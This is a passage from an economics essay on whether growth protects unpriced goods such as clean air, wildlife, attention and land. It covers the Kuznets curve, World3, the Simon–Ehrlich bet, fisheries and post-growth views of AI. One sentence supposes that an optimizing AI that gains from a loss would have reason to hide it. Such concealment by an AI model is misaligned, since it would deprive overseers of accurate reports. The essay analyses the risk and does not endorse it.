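Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies*, they use data on 191 countries from 1989 to 2022 to estimate that carbon dioxide emissions per person peak at an income of about $25,000. They also summarize several surveys covering about 200 articles, of which about 80 percent support the curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as income grows. But 40 percent of the articles study a single country, so many of these results may not apply elsewhere. The meta-analysis *Economic growth and environmental quality* used 588 earlier results and found that the choice of data, method and pollutant affected whether a curve appeared. It found no support for one for greenhouse gases.

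Bettarelli and colleagues use the standard equation that Stern criticizes, so their turning point could partly result from data that drift over time. They count only the carbon dioxide that each country emits within its borders, so a country that closed its steelworks and imported steel would look cleaner. Stern found, however, that such shifts explain little of the fall in rich countries' pollutant emissions.

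The policy finding is more useful here than the turning point. Countries with stricter climate policies had lower emissions at a given income, and their emissions responded less to growth. Carbon taxes made the most difference. Countries that tax carbon may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, but the result suggests that higher income reduces emissions partly through rules that governments have to choose.

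### Why does smoke fit the curve better than carbon dioxide?

People can see and smell smoke, and it makes them cough, but carbon dioxide is invisible and much of its harm comes decades later and far away. Getting richer doesn't make people demand protection against a loss they don't notice. An optimizer that gained from a loss would have a reason to hide it, and rising incomes can hide a loss without anyone trying, as the growing-budget example showed.

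People who grow richer may value a clean lake more and still not donate to clean it. Suppose the cleanup costs $1 million, and each of the 100,000 households around the lake would pay $50 to have it clean. The cleanup is worth $5 million to them, but a household that donates $50 pays for only one twenty-thousandth of it and gets a quarter of a cent's worth of benefit. Each household does better by leaving the cost to the others, which economists call free riding. If every household became rich enough to value a clean lake at $500, a $50 donation would still return only two and a half cents. A tax of $10 per household would pay for the cleanup at either level of income, if the residents have a government that can collect it.

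A city or a nation can pass such a tax, or ban the dirtiest fuels, and its own residents will breathe the cleaner air. Los Angeles County exceeded the US smog standard on 71 days in 1980 and on 11 in 1998, according to Costa and Kahn. But a country with 1 percent of the world's people gets only roughly 1 percent of the benefit of its own carbon dioxide cuts, if the damage is spread evenly. So national governments face the same temptation as the households around the lake, and there is no world government to tax them.

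City air clears soon after the smoke stops, so a country that gets rich first and cleans up later can recover most of what it lost, apart from the lives and health of people who breathed the smoke. The economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues warned in 1995 that a policy of growing first assumes that no damage is too severe to undo. That assumption is false for the extinction of a species and largely false for carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries. Richer people can later pay to adapt to such losses, but they can't reverse them.

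For growth to lead to protection, the people who suffer a loss must have the money to prevent it. Some early studies found that pollution starts to fall when income reaches a turning point near the world's average, and the World Bank inferred that further growth would soon reduce pollution. But most of the world earned less than the average, which a rich minority pulled up. Simulations that accounted for this showed damage rising for a long time, even assuming that pollution does fall past the turning point. In an AI economy whose gains went to a few owners, average income could likewise pass any turning point while the people living beside smokestacks had no more to spend on clean air than before.

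## How well have predictions of resource scarcity done?

Growth can help people pay for clean air only if it lasts long enough to make them richer. Since the early 1800s, pessimists have predicted that shortages of land, food or metals would soon halt growth. If they were right, the budget would stop growing and the results on omitted attributes would apply largely unchanged. The best-known modern warning is *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants.

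### How World3 produces overshoot

The team's computer model, World3, simulates population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) traces World3's design to Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, a method for modeling systems with feedback and delays.

Population and industry grow exponentially in World3, because more people have more children and more factories make more equipment for building factories. Both draw on stocks that don't grow. If known reserves of a metal would last s years at today's rate of use, they would last only ln(rs + 1)/r years if use grew at rate r. Known reserves of chromium in 1970 would have lasted 420 years at that year's rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. With the same growth in use, reserves five times as large would have lasted 154 years.

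Growth could slow smoothly if people responded to shortages at once, but in World3 they respond late. Some pollutants take up to 20 years to make people ill, and a population can keep growing for 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children on average. Suppose people cut a pollutant only when they see the harm, 20 years after emissions pass the safe level. If emissions grow by 1 percent a year, they will be 22 percent above the safe level by then. At 5 percent a year they will be 2.7 times the safe level, and at 20 percent they will be 38 times. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving, where people who take longer to react have to go more slowly.

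The *standard run* assumes no great change in how the world works, and resources run short first. As mines run down, extracting the same amount of metal and fuel takes more machinery, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Eventually machines wear out faster than industry replaces them, so industry shrinks. Farming and health care shrink too, because they depend on industry for fertilizer, electricity and equipment. Population rises for a while longer and then falls.

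### What did the book predict?

Meadows and colleagues then added more hopeful assumptions, most of them starting in 1975. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Recycling cuts the need for new resources to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
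| Each hectare yields twice as much food | Pollution |
| Couples have only the children they want | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together |

Growth ends before 2100 in every run of the model. Yet Meadows and colleagues stress that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They trust the model only up to the point where growth stops, because people would change their behavior once a collapse began. They also think people could avoid collapse by deliberately limiting growth.

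The book therefore doesn't forecast a collapse in any particular year. It also doesn't forecast that the world would run out of gold by 1979 or oil by 1990. Its table shows the reserves known at the time lasting 9 years for gold and 20 for oil if use kept growing, but the book explains that prices, new mining methods and substitutes would change those figures.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) makes two predictions that could turn out false. The first is that, without major change, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The second is that most of the important nonrenewable resources will be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand keeps growing exponentially, whatever people discover, recycle or replace. Both deadlines fall around 2072.

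### Nordhaus's criticisms

The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's earlier model in 1973. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes Nordhaus's complaint that Forrester predicted a peak in living standards in 1990 "without the scantest reference to economic theory or empirical data". In an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Nordhaus added that population in Forrester's model grows faster as people get richer, whereas almost every study had found the opposite. The model also left out inventions and the prices that would make firms save or recycle a scarce material.

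Part of this criticism doesn't apply to World3, in which people want fewer children as industrial output per person rises. Meadows and colleagues also built a separate model of a metal like chromium, in which a rising price makes buyers use less and switch to other metals. Mining in that model still practically stops after 125 years, and doubling the reserves adds only 20 years. The complaint about inventions is harder to answer. The MIT team could add single improvements, as in the table, but nothing in World3 lets people keep finding ways to get more from the same inputs.

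Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, shows how much this omission matters. In a simple economy with a fixed amount of land and a shrinking stock of resources, output per person can keep growing if

h > (1 − ω − δ)n + λμ,

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth and μ is the rate at which resource use declines as the stock runs down. The other symbols are the weights of labor (ω), capital (δ) and resources (λ) in production. Nordhaus sets these at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with population growth of 1 percent and μ at 0.5 percent. Progress then has to exceed 0.25 percent a year, and in rich countries it has historically run at 1 to 2 percent. Slightly below the threshold, the economy decays towards nothing. Slightly above it, living standards rise forever.

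This result assumes that labor and capital can always replace resources. If every unit of output requires some minimum amount of a resource, the economy shrinks along with the resource unless technology keeps lowering that minimum. Nordhaus accepts that only evidence can show which case is true, and that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it".

Nordhaus's own forecast was mild. He estimated that scarce energy, minerals and land, together with pollution and global warming, would leave world output in 2050 about 19 percent lower than if resources stayed as plentiful as before. This would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Pollution and warming account for only about 5 of the 19 points, and this part of the estimate is the least reliable because neither has a market price. In the MacroBusiness article, the economist Steve Keen argues that Nordhaus's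 later work on climate change lacks sound data too.

### Comparing the scenarios with the data

According to Resilience, world industrial output in the standard run falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s. The researcher Graham Turner compared the scenarios with observed data and found that the data most closely matched one that ends in collapse. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) repeated the exercise with newer data and four scenarios, and Turner's closest match was no longer among the two that fitted best. In one of those two, the world has twice the resources and collapses from pollution, and in the other, rapid technological progress leads to a decline without a collapse. The differences in fit were often small, and the four scenarios separate much more clearly after 2020.

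A good fit before that date shows mainly that World3 reproduces growth, which a model without any limits would also do. If one quantity grows by 3 percent a year forever and another starts at the same pace but levels off at 100 times its original size, they differ by about 2 percent after fifty years. Similarly, in the standard run, 95 percent of the resources from 1900 remain in 1970, so seventy years of data could hardly show whether the MIT team had the size of the stock right.

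The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, allows a sharper test. Nordhaus reports that in its baseline scenario, food production per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 percent over three decades. But *Truth Serum* quotes research by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak which found that the supply of calories per person rose between 1994 and 2004. The baseline therefore put the peak in food production too early.

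*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to fit the data better. The new run still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The run is weak support for a collapse, because data from a period of growth can't test the equations that produce the decline. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* interprets the recalibrated run as implying a marked slump by 2025, and finds that motor vehicle production didn't follow that path. But vehicles are only one industry, and the slump may just be late.

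Ugo Bardi, who defends the MIT models on Resilience, argues that economists expect smooth and gradual change while real systems sometimes crash. He is right that steady growth can't rule out a later collapse. For the same reason, a model's fit to the years of growth doesn't show that a collapse is coming.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought raw materials would get cheaper in the long run, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* had warned that population growth would outrun food and resources. He and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at the prices of September 29, 1980. If the metals were worth more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich's side the difference.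 If they were worth less, Ehrlich's side would pay Simon the difference.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88, a drop of about 72 percent after inflation. The basket's value fell by $576.07, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for that amount. Donella Meadows, the first author of *The Limits to Growth*, reported that Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far.

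Some of Simon's winnings had little to do with human ingenuity. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) show that international agreements kept the price of tin artificially high until 1985, when the council that ran them collapsed. The bet started while those agreements were in force.

### Would Simon have won in other decades?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the bet in each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. He would also have won 59.5 percent of bets lasting 25 years. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for him, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 would have been the best.

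These figures make Ehrlich's case look stronger than it is, because most of the periods overlap and the data contain only about eleven separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won bets in five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century.

The terms of the bet also favored Ehrlich. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 of each, or $400 in total, becomes $500, although prices have not risen on the whole. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold metals he didn't own and hoped to buy them back for less. He could win at most $1,000, but his possible loss had no limit.

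One decade of metal prices is weak evidence about scarcity. Nordhaus compared American resource prices with wages from 1870 to 1989 to measure how long people had to work to buy a given amount. By this measure, copper, iron ore, lead and zinc became cheaper by 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year over roughly a century. In 1970, coal and oil cost less than a fifth of what they had in 1880. Even farmland became cheaper, by 0.8 percent a year from 1890. But most of these declines stopped around 1970, and the price of standing timber rose by 1.5 percent a year between 1910 and 1986. In 1996, Simon bet $1,000 that the price of timber would fall within five years, but he lost and paid the following year.

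Nordhaus compares metal prices with wages, while Kiel and colleagues compare them with consumer prices, which partly explains why their conclusions differ so much. Suppose wages rise 2 percent a year after inflation, and a metal's price rises 0.5 percent. After a century, the metal costs 65 percent more relative to other goods, but an hour's work buys more than four times as much of it. Ehrlich would win bets on such a metal even though workers could afford more of it each year. Even after adjusting only for inflation, Wellmer and Kürsten found that copper had become cheaper since 1900 and that zinc's price had generally held steady.

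### Why do higher prices relieve scarcity?

Simon expected temporary shortages, but he thought they would eventually make materials more abundant. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* explains his reasoning. When a material's price jumps, people use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. The new mines and methods remain after the shortage ends, so the price can end up lower than before.

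This also explains why known reserves are a poor guide to how much is left. Mining companies have little reason to look for ore they won't sell for decades, and a higher price makes it worthwhile to search further and dig up poorer ore. In 1970 the known reserves of copper would have lasted only 21 years if use had grown as expected, yet copper cost less in 1990 than in 1980, after inflation.

Memory chips are scarce now because AI data centers need so many of them. If Simon was right, higher prices will make phone and computer manufacturers use memory more sparingly and give chipmakers a reason to expand. Memory factories take years to build, so nobody can yet tell whether chips will end up cheaper than before. Meanwhile, chips go to the buyers who will pay most, and some people who can afford only a cheap phone may go without a new one. The case tests only part of Simon's argument, because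 the shortage is of factories rather than raw material.

### Goods without an owner or a price

Simon's account depends on people having to pay for the resources they use. A company that uses tin has to buy it, so an AI that maximized the company's profit would use less tin whenever the price rose. The record of metal prices is therefore good evidence about scarce goods that a proxy counts, but provides very little evidence about goods that it leaves out.

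In a 1974 interview, Nordhaus was less worried about coal, ores and oil, where a rising price gives warning of a shortage, but he didn't expect the price system to protect clean air and water. Governments could create a price by taxing pollution. By 1992 he had concluded that legislators were unreceptive to the idea.

A price is not enough to conserve a resource that nobody owns. Whalers could sell a whale once they had caught it, but nobody owned the whales still in the sea. Meadows and colleagues describe how whalers met each shortage with more power and better technology, and depleted one species after another. The whalers searched harder and found substitutes, which is much of what Simon expected people to do. But no whaler could gain by leaving whales to breed, because a competitor would catch them, so a higher price would only have sped up the hunt.

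Extracting new supplies can also damage the surrounding land and water. *The Limits to Growth* quotes the geologist Thomas Lovering, who estimated that extracting metal from ordinary granite produces at least 2,000 times as much waste as metal. If mining companies don't have to pay for this damage, metal can stay cheap while the damage grows, and a chart of metal prices would not show it.

After losing his bet with Simon, Ehrlich told Donella Meadows's readers that the price of metals was a minor point and that he worried most about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human impact. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider then offered Simon a second set of bets, on 15 trends that included carbon dioxide in the air, the area of tropical forest and the number of surviving species. Simon refused, saying it was like betting on the condition of the track instead of on how well the athletes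 would perform.

Simon would have lost 11 of the 15 bets. *Truth Serum* quotes a reply from Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak that he would have won almost all of them if the two sides had chosen measures of human welfare. Life expectancy, for instance, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. Simon's comparison with athletics works well for things people want only as a means to something else. A family with an electric stove loses nothing by having less firewood. But many people value forests and wild animals for their own sake, and for them the loss of a species lowers true utility directly, even if everyone lives longer.

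## What happens to attention, land and ecosystems as output grows?

Growth can use up an unpriced good when the good renews slowly, a growing industry needs more of it, and users don't pay for the damage they do. This happened with whales, and a change in any of these conditions would have saved many of them. Whales that bred faster might have kept up with demand, an industry that burned kerosene would not have needed whale oil, and whalers would have caught fewer whales if they had had to pay for each one.

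Growth threatens attention, land and ecosystems to different degrees, depending on whether the total amount of each can increase, who pays for its use and whether people can reverse a loss.

### Attention

Everyone has 24 hours a day, and growth can only change how people divide them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over averaged 9 hours of sleep, 5.2 hours of leisure, 3 hours of work and 2 hours of household activities a day in 2025. If machines took over all the work and household activities, leisure would roughly double to about 10 hours, but that doubling could happen only once, whether the economy grew tenfold or a thousandfold.

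The economist Herbert Simon explained why this total comes under pressure in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as a large number of rabbits makes lettuce scarce.

Simon added that recipients bear most of the cost. Suppose an AI writes an advertisement for less than a cent, and 1,000 people each spend ten seconds recognizing and deleting it. Together they lose almost three hours, worth about $56 at $20 an hour, and the sender pays for none of it. AI makes messages cheaper to write, which gives senders a reason to send more, but it doesn't reduce the time recipients spend reading them.

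AI can also help recipients. Simon thought an information system saves an organization's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that test, an assistant that reads 100 messages and shows its user three saves attention, while one that turns three notes into a 20-page report uses it up. A company that earns money from the hours people spend on its product has little reason to build an assistant that saves their attention.

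Even without advertisers, growth can make time feel scarcer. The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that when an hour of work produces more, people also want more from each free hour. They can't make the hour longer, so they spend more on goods to use in it. Someone whose income doubles while their free time stays at five hours a day has twice as much to spend on each of those hours. People spend less time on long conversations and walks and more on activities that require a boat or a ticket, and the boat also takes time to choose and maintain.

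Time diaries fit part of this account. Between 2015 and 2025, the time Americans spent socializing fell from 41 to 35 minutes a day, and the time they spent playing games or using a computer for leisure rose from 25 to 37 minutes. Television still took up half of all leisure time. But these figures don't show that screen time replaced time with friends. The survey counts social media as computer use, even when people use it to keep in touch. It also records only the main activity, so talking to a friend while cooking counts as cooking.

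EMARKETER's *US Adults Will Spend 12:55 a Day With Media in 2026* (2025) forecasts enough media time to fill most of a 15-hour waking day. The forecast counts an hour of watching television while using a phone as two hours. Media companies can sell both hours to advertisers, but the viewer has only one hour of attention to divide between the two screens.

AI products take up a small but fast-growing part of the day. The research firm Sensor Tower (2026) projected in June that time spent in generative AI apps would more than double in a year. It had already grown more than a hundredfold in three years, according to Webrazzi's *Yapay zeka uygulamalarında geçirilen süre üç yılda 100 katın üzerinde arttı* (2026), a Turkish report on the same research. New users account for some of this growth, but no individual could double their use every year for long, since one hour a day would become 16 after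 four years.

American teenagers still spend far less time on AI than on other screens. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, while those who had used AI the previous day spent about an hour on it. OpenAI reports a lower average for ChatGPT, under 15 minutes a day, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The institute's figure includes other chatbots and leaves out teenagers who hadn't used one that day. Only 11 percent of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", perhaps because many treat it as a tool. If AI helps them finish homework sooner, it may save them more time than they spend using it.

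People can't recover wasted hours, but they can avoid wasting more by changing their habits, as many participants in the Facebook trial did. The loss lasts longer when the hours belonged to a period that won't return, such as a child's early years.

### Land

The supply of land is almost as fixed as the supply of time, but most land has an owner and a price. Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, compiled house prices in 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly level until the mid-twentieth century, then rose to 3.3 times their 1950 level by 2012. In the last decades of the twentieth century, they rose much faster than incomes.

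To find out why, Knoll and colleagues treated a house as a combination of land and a building. If each accounts for half the value, then

growth in house prices = √(growth in land prices × growth in construction costs),

where growth means the later price divided by the earlier one. From 1950 to 2012, construction costs rose to 1.5 times their original level and land prices to 7.5 times. The square root of 1.5 × 7.5 is about 3.3. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the two contributions add up, land accounts for 84 percent of the increase. The figure is 76 percent if land makes up a quarter of a house's value and 92 percent if it makes up three quarters.

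Knoll and colleagues calculated most of these land prices from house prices and construction costs, so their method attributes to land any increase in house prices that construction costs don't explain. In the four countries where they could compare the results with recorded land prices, the trends were nearly identical, which makes it unlikely that the method created the increase.

The results support the economist David Ricardo's 1817 argument that growth increases demand for land but can't increase its supply, so landowners gain more than other people. Yet residential land cost no more in the 1960s than before the First World War, although people had become much richer and more numerous.

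Faster transport is a plausible reason. For a half-hour commute, someone who walks at 5 kilometers an hour has to live within 2.5 kilometers of work, an area of about 20 square kilometers. At 30 kilometers an hour, the radius is 15 kilometers and the area about 700 square kilometers. Trains, trams and cars therefore brought far more existing land within reach of jobs. Once most families had a car, further gains in speed may have mattered less, and traffic slowed many journeys.

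Taller buildings also fit more housing on the same land. In Knoll and colleagues' model, which gives land and construction equal weight, doubling the housing on a plot takes four times as much construction. Robots that made construction cheaper would help if local rules allowed taller buildings.

A developer has to pay for a field but not for the neighbors' lost view or the birds' lost nesting sites. Land therefore goes to the use that pays best, regardless of what it provided for free. Farmland also has a market price, which in 11 countries more than doubled after inflation between 1900 and 2012. Nordhaus found that American farmland nevertheless became cheaper relative to wages, which rose even faster.

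Data centers add to the competition for land in particular places. The site that Meta chose in 2024 for a data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, covers 2,250 acres, or about 9 square kilometers. A thousand sites of that size would take up only about 0.1 percent of the United States, so data centers are unlikely to cause a national shortage of land. But they need a large supply of electricity and often water, which limits where companies can build them. People who live nearby bear the noise and the extra demand on local supplies, while customers everywhere use the computing.

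People can demolish a data center and farm the land again, but an old forest or a deep soil takes centuries to form. When builders destroy one, the loss is effectively permanent for the people living there.

### Natural capital

Economists call the stock of forests, soils, fisheries and other natural assets *natural capital*. Unlike land area, it can grow, though often slowly. The Dasgupta Review (2021), which the economist Partha Dasgupta led for the British Treasury, reports that *produced capital* (roads, buildings and machines) doubled per person worldwide between 1992 and 2014. Over the same period, *human capital*, which includes education and skills, rose by about 13 percent per person, while natural capital fell by nearly 40 percent per person.

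World population grew by about a third over the same years, so the total stock of natural capital fell by roughly a fifth. The rest of the decline per person came from dividing the stock among more people. These figures are rough because researchers had to estimate values for many things that nobody sells. The Dasgupta Review also gives an estimate that maintaining current living standards would take 1.6 Earths. People can use more than one Earth provides for a while by running down the stock.

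Monitored populations of wild animals have also shrunk on average. The Living Planet Index, which the conservation organization WWF publishes with the Zoological Society of London, tracks 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) reports that these populations declined by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022.

The 73 percent decline is an average across populations, not the share of animals that have disappeared. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that half of the populations shrank, 43 percent grew and 7 percent were stable. The index averages proportional changes by multiplying them together and taking a root. If one population falls from 100 animals to 10 and another rises from 100 to 190, the total is still 200, but the index falls by 56 percent because the square root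 of 0.1 × 1.9 is 0.44.

*The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends the index as an early warning, because populations shrink before species die out. But the size of the decline depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017), the team behind the index introduced a weighting that gives more influence to regions and groups with many species. The index fell 58 percent between 1970 and 2012 with this weighting, and 20 percent without it.

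Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, found other problems. A proportional change from zero is undefined, so when a series of counts includes a zero, the index adds 1 percent of the population's average size to every year's figure. A fall to zero then looks like a roughly hundredfold drop. Researchers rarely start counting animals where there are none, so zeros appear more often at the end of a series than at the start. Removing the zeros reduced the overall decline from 67 to 48 percent. Four counts of one viper population in the 1970s turned an increase for a region covering Europe and much of Asia into a decrease.

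Some of the zeros record real local extinctions, so leaving them out also discards the worst losses. Toszogyova and colleagues want researchers to measure extinctions separately, and they warn that their corrections don't prove nature is in better shape. Many habitats became farms or towns before anyone had counted the animals. WWF points to other evidence of decline, including a documented extinction rate at least 100 times the natural one. The 73 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of wildlife loss, but the evidence of serious loss doesn't depend on it.

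People have some economic reason to stop the decline, since WWF estimates that about half of the world's GDP depends on nature in some way. That reason covers the pollinators that crops need, but not species that production doesn't depend on, such as a rare frog.

Governments often subsidize activities that damage ecosystems. In 2022, countries agreed to cut incentives that harm biodiversity, including subsidies, by at least $500 billion a year by 2030. Xinhua's *COP17 faces test of turning biodiversity pledges into action* (2026) cites an analysis that found only about 5 percent of countries have set a numerical target for these cuts. Farmers or fishers who would lose a subsidy know exactly what it is worth to them, whereas the benefits of conservation come later and everyone shares them. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Report Finds Growing Global Commitment to Biodiversity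 Goals* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the national targets that governments assessed are on track.

### How better boats can empty a fishery

A standard model of a fishery shows how technology can destroy a stock that had been stable for years. Suppose a sea can support at most 1,000 tons of fish. A stock of N tons grows by

0.4 × N × (1 − N/1,000)

tons a year. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and when the sea is almost full, and it peaks at 100 tons a year when the stock is 500 tons. The stock is stable when the fleet catches exactly what it adds. The number of boats stays the same in each row of the table, and only their technology improves.

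| Share of the stock that boats catch each year | Stable stock (tons) | Catch per year (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 750 | 75 |
| 20 percent | 500 | 100 |
| 30 percent | 250 | 75 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the boats' power increases the catch by a third, and doubling it again wipes out the fish. If better sonar, engines and nets raise the share of the fish that the fleet catches by 3 percent a year, that share takes 47 years to go from 10 percent to 40 percent, which is two doublings. At 20 percent a year, it takes less than eight years.

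Rapid improvement also hides the danger from anyone who judges the fishery by its output, because the catch peaks just before the collapse. If the stock starts stable at 750 tons and the share caught grows by 20 percent a year, the catch rises for eight years and reaches 178 tons, more than twice its original level. By then the stock has fallen by 45 percent, and the boats are taking a larger share than it could replace at any size.

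Fishing fleets usually stop before they catch the last fish, because the catch no longer covers their costs. But a boat that catches twice as much from the same stock, at the same cost, breaks even with half as many fish left. If scarcity raises the price of fish, fishing stays profitable for even longer.

A limit on the total catch reverses the effect of technology. If the fleet may take no more than 90 tons a year, the stock settles at about 660 tons however good the boats become. Better boats then catch the same amount of fish with less fuel and labor, so everyone can be richer without harming the stock. If fishing stopped when 50 tons remained, the stock in the model would take about eight years to recover to nearly 500 tons. Real recoveries are less certain, since a scattered population may struggle to breed and other species may take its place.

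### The post-growth argument

Some economists conclude that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this *post-growth* view to AI. They argue that an economy that aims at endless growth is misaligned with human well-being, so AI systems that companies develop within it are likely to be misaligned too.

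The environmental argument is that economic activity depends closely on energy and materials. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more instead of using fewer resources, which economists call the *rebound effect*. If a factory halves the water it uses per shirt and then makes three times as many shirts, it uses 50 percent more water. Faster growth makes an increase in resource use harder to avoid. To keep total use constant, an economy growing by 3 percent a year has to cut resource use per unit of output by about 3 percent a year, while one growing by 25 percent has to cut it by 20 percent a year.

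O'Neill and colleagues would make AI a *satisficer* instead of an optimizer. An optimizer seeks as much as possible of something, whereas a satisficer aims for enough of several things without pushing any of them to an extreme. They take those things from the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a ring whose inner edge marks people's basic needs and whose outer edge marks ecological limits. They would also set legal caps on energy and material use.

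Satisficing removes one premise of Theorem 1, that more of what the proxy counts always raises the proxy's value. Suppose the optimizer in Neth's example stops once happiness reaches 5, which uses 32 units of budget. With a budget of 33, beauty is still at zero. With a budget of 65, the other 33 units could raise beauty to about 5. Satisficing therefore protects omitted attributes better in a rich society than in a poor one, which is a difficulty for an argument against growth. However, the satisficer has no reason to spend the remaining budget on beauty, and the protection disappears if what people consider enough rises with their income.

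The evidence for this position is mixed. Produced capital doubled while natural capital fell, and O'Neill and colleagues cite research that people have already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits to safe environmental change. But they offer no measurements of how AI has affected the Doughnut as a whole. In their hypothetical scenario, AI reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution but increases climate change and water use. Caps deal with such environmental damage more directly than ending growth would. A 90-ton limit kept the fishery safe whether or not the economy around it grew, but without a limit, better boats could have emptied it even in an economy that had stopped growing.

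### Can technology spare land?

Defenders of growth reply that better technology can also allow people to produce more from less land and leave the rest to nature. Their best evidence comes from farming. According to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's cereal harvest more than tripled between 1961 and 2020, while the area planted with cereals grew by less than a fifth. At 1961 yields, the 2020 harvest would have required more than three times the land used in 1961. This comparison overstates the land saved, because lower yields would have made food more expensive and people would have bought less of it.

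The amount of land that higher crop yields spare depends on how much more people buy when the price falls, which is called the rebound effect. Suppose yields double and the price of a crop halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy 41 percent more and the crop needs 29 percent less land. If the elasticity is 2, they buy four times as much and the crop needs twice as much land. People can eat only so much wheat, so worldwide demand for staple foods is closer to the first case. Demand for the soybeans or palm oil exported by a single region is closer to the second, because the region can sell far more without lowering the world price much. Higher yields in such a region may then save forests elsewhere but give local farmers a reason to clear more forest.

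Some damaged wildlife populations have recovered. The number of wild tigers has risen by more than 70 percent in 15 years, and green turtles and Atlantic bluefin tuna are no longer listed as endangered, according to Discover Wildlife's *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"* (2026). These recoveries happened while the world economy was growing, so wildlife can recover during growth, but they don't show that growth was the cause. WWF attributes the return of wildlife to deliberate conservation work.

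Projections give some support to both post-growth economists and their critics. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* describes a study that projected extinction risk for land-dwelling carnivores and hoofed mammals to 2050. If present trends continue, the risk rises for 8 to 23 percent of the species. If people change what they consume and restore habitats, the overall risk falls at first and then stabilizes until 2030. This improvement depends on lower demand for land, as the economists would expect, and on turning spared land back into habitat, as the critics propose. When the researchers included the animals' responses to climate change, the early gains gave way to a decline, since spared land does little for a species that can no longer live in its climate.

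When farmers stop using land, its owner may sell it for houses, timber or a data center rather than let it become habitat. The land will stay wild only if someone who values wildlife owns it or has enough political influence to protect it.

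## Can growth enlarge people's political influence?

Growth can make everyone richer, but it can't give everyone more influence over a collective decision, because the decision has only one outcome. When a town of 1,000 people votes on whether to build a road, each resident has a thousandth of the say. If the town becomes ten times as rich, each resident still has a thousandth, and anyone who gets more takes it from the others. People usually need enough influence to win a collective decision if they want to keep a forest wild, limit a fleet's catch or tax a pollutant. They would also need influence to correct an AI system that was pursuing the wrong objective on a large scale.

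### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch called things that growth can't multiply *positional goods*. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs the concept from Hirsch's 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Positional goods are scarce, and their supply can't increase much, at least for some time, without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include paintings by old masters, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. A person's chance of getting one depends on their rank in income or education. If two homes are for sale in the best neighborhood, the two highest bidders get them, whether they earn $50,000 or $500,000 a year.

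Hirsch thought that much of the effort people put into this competition was wasted. If ten candidates for one job each study for two more years to stand out, they spend twenty years between them, and nine still don't get the job. According to *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), such contests become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet people's basic needs.

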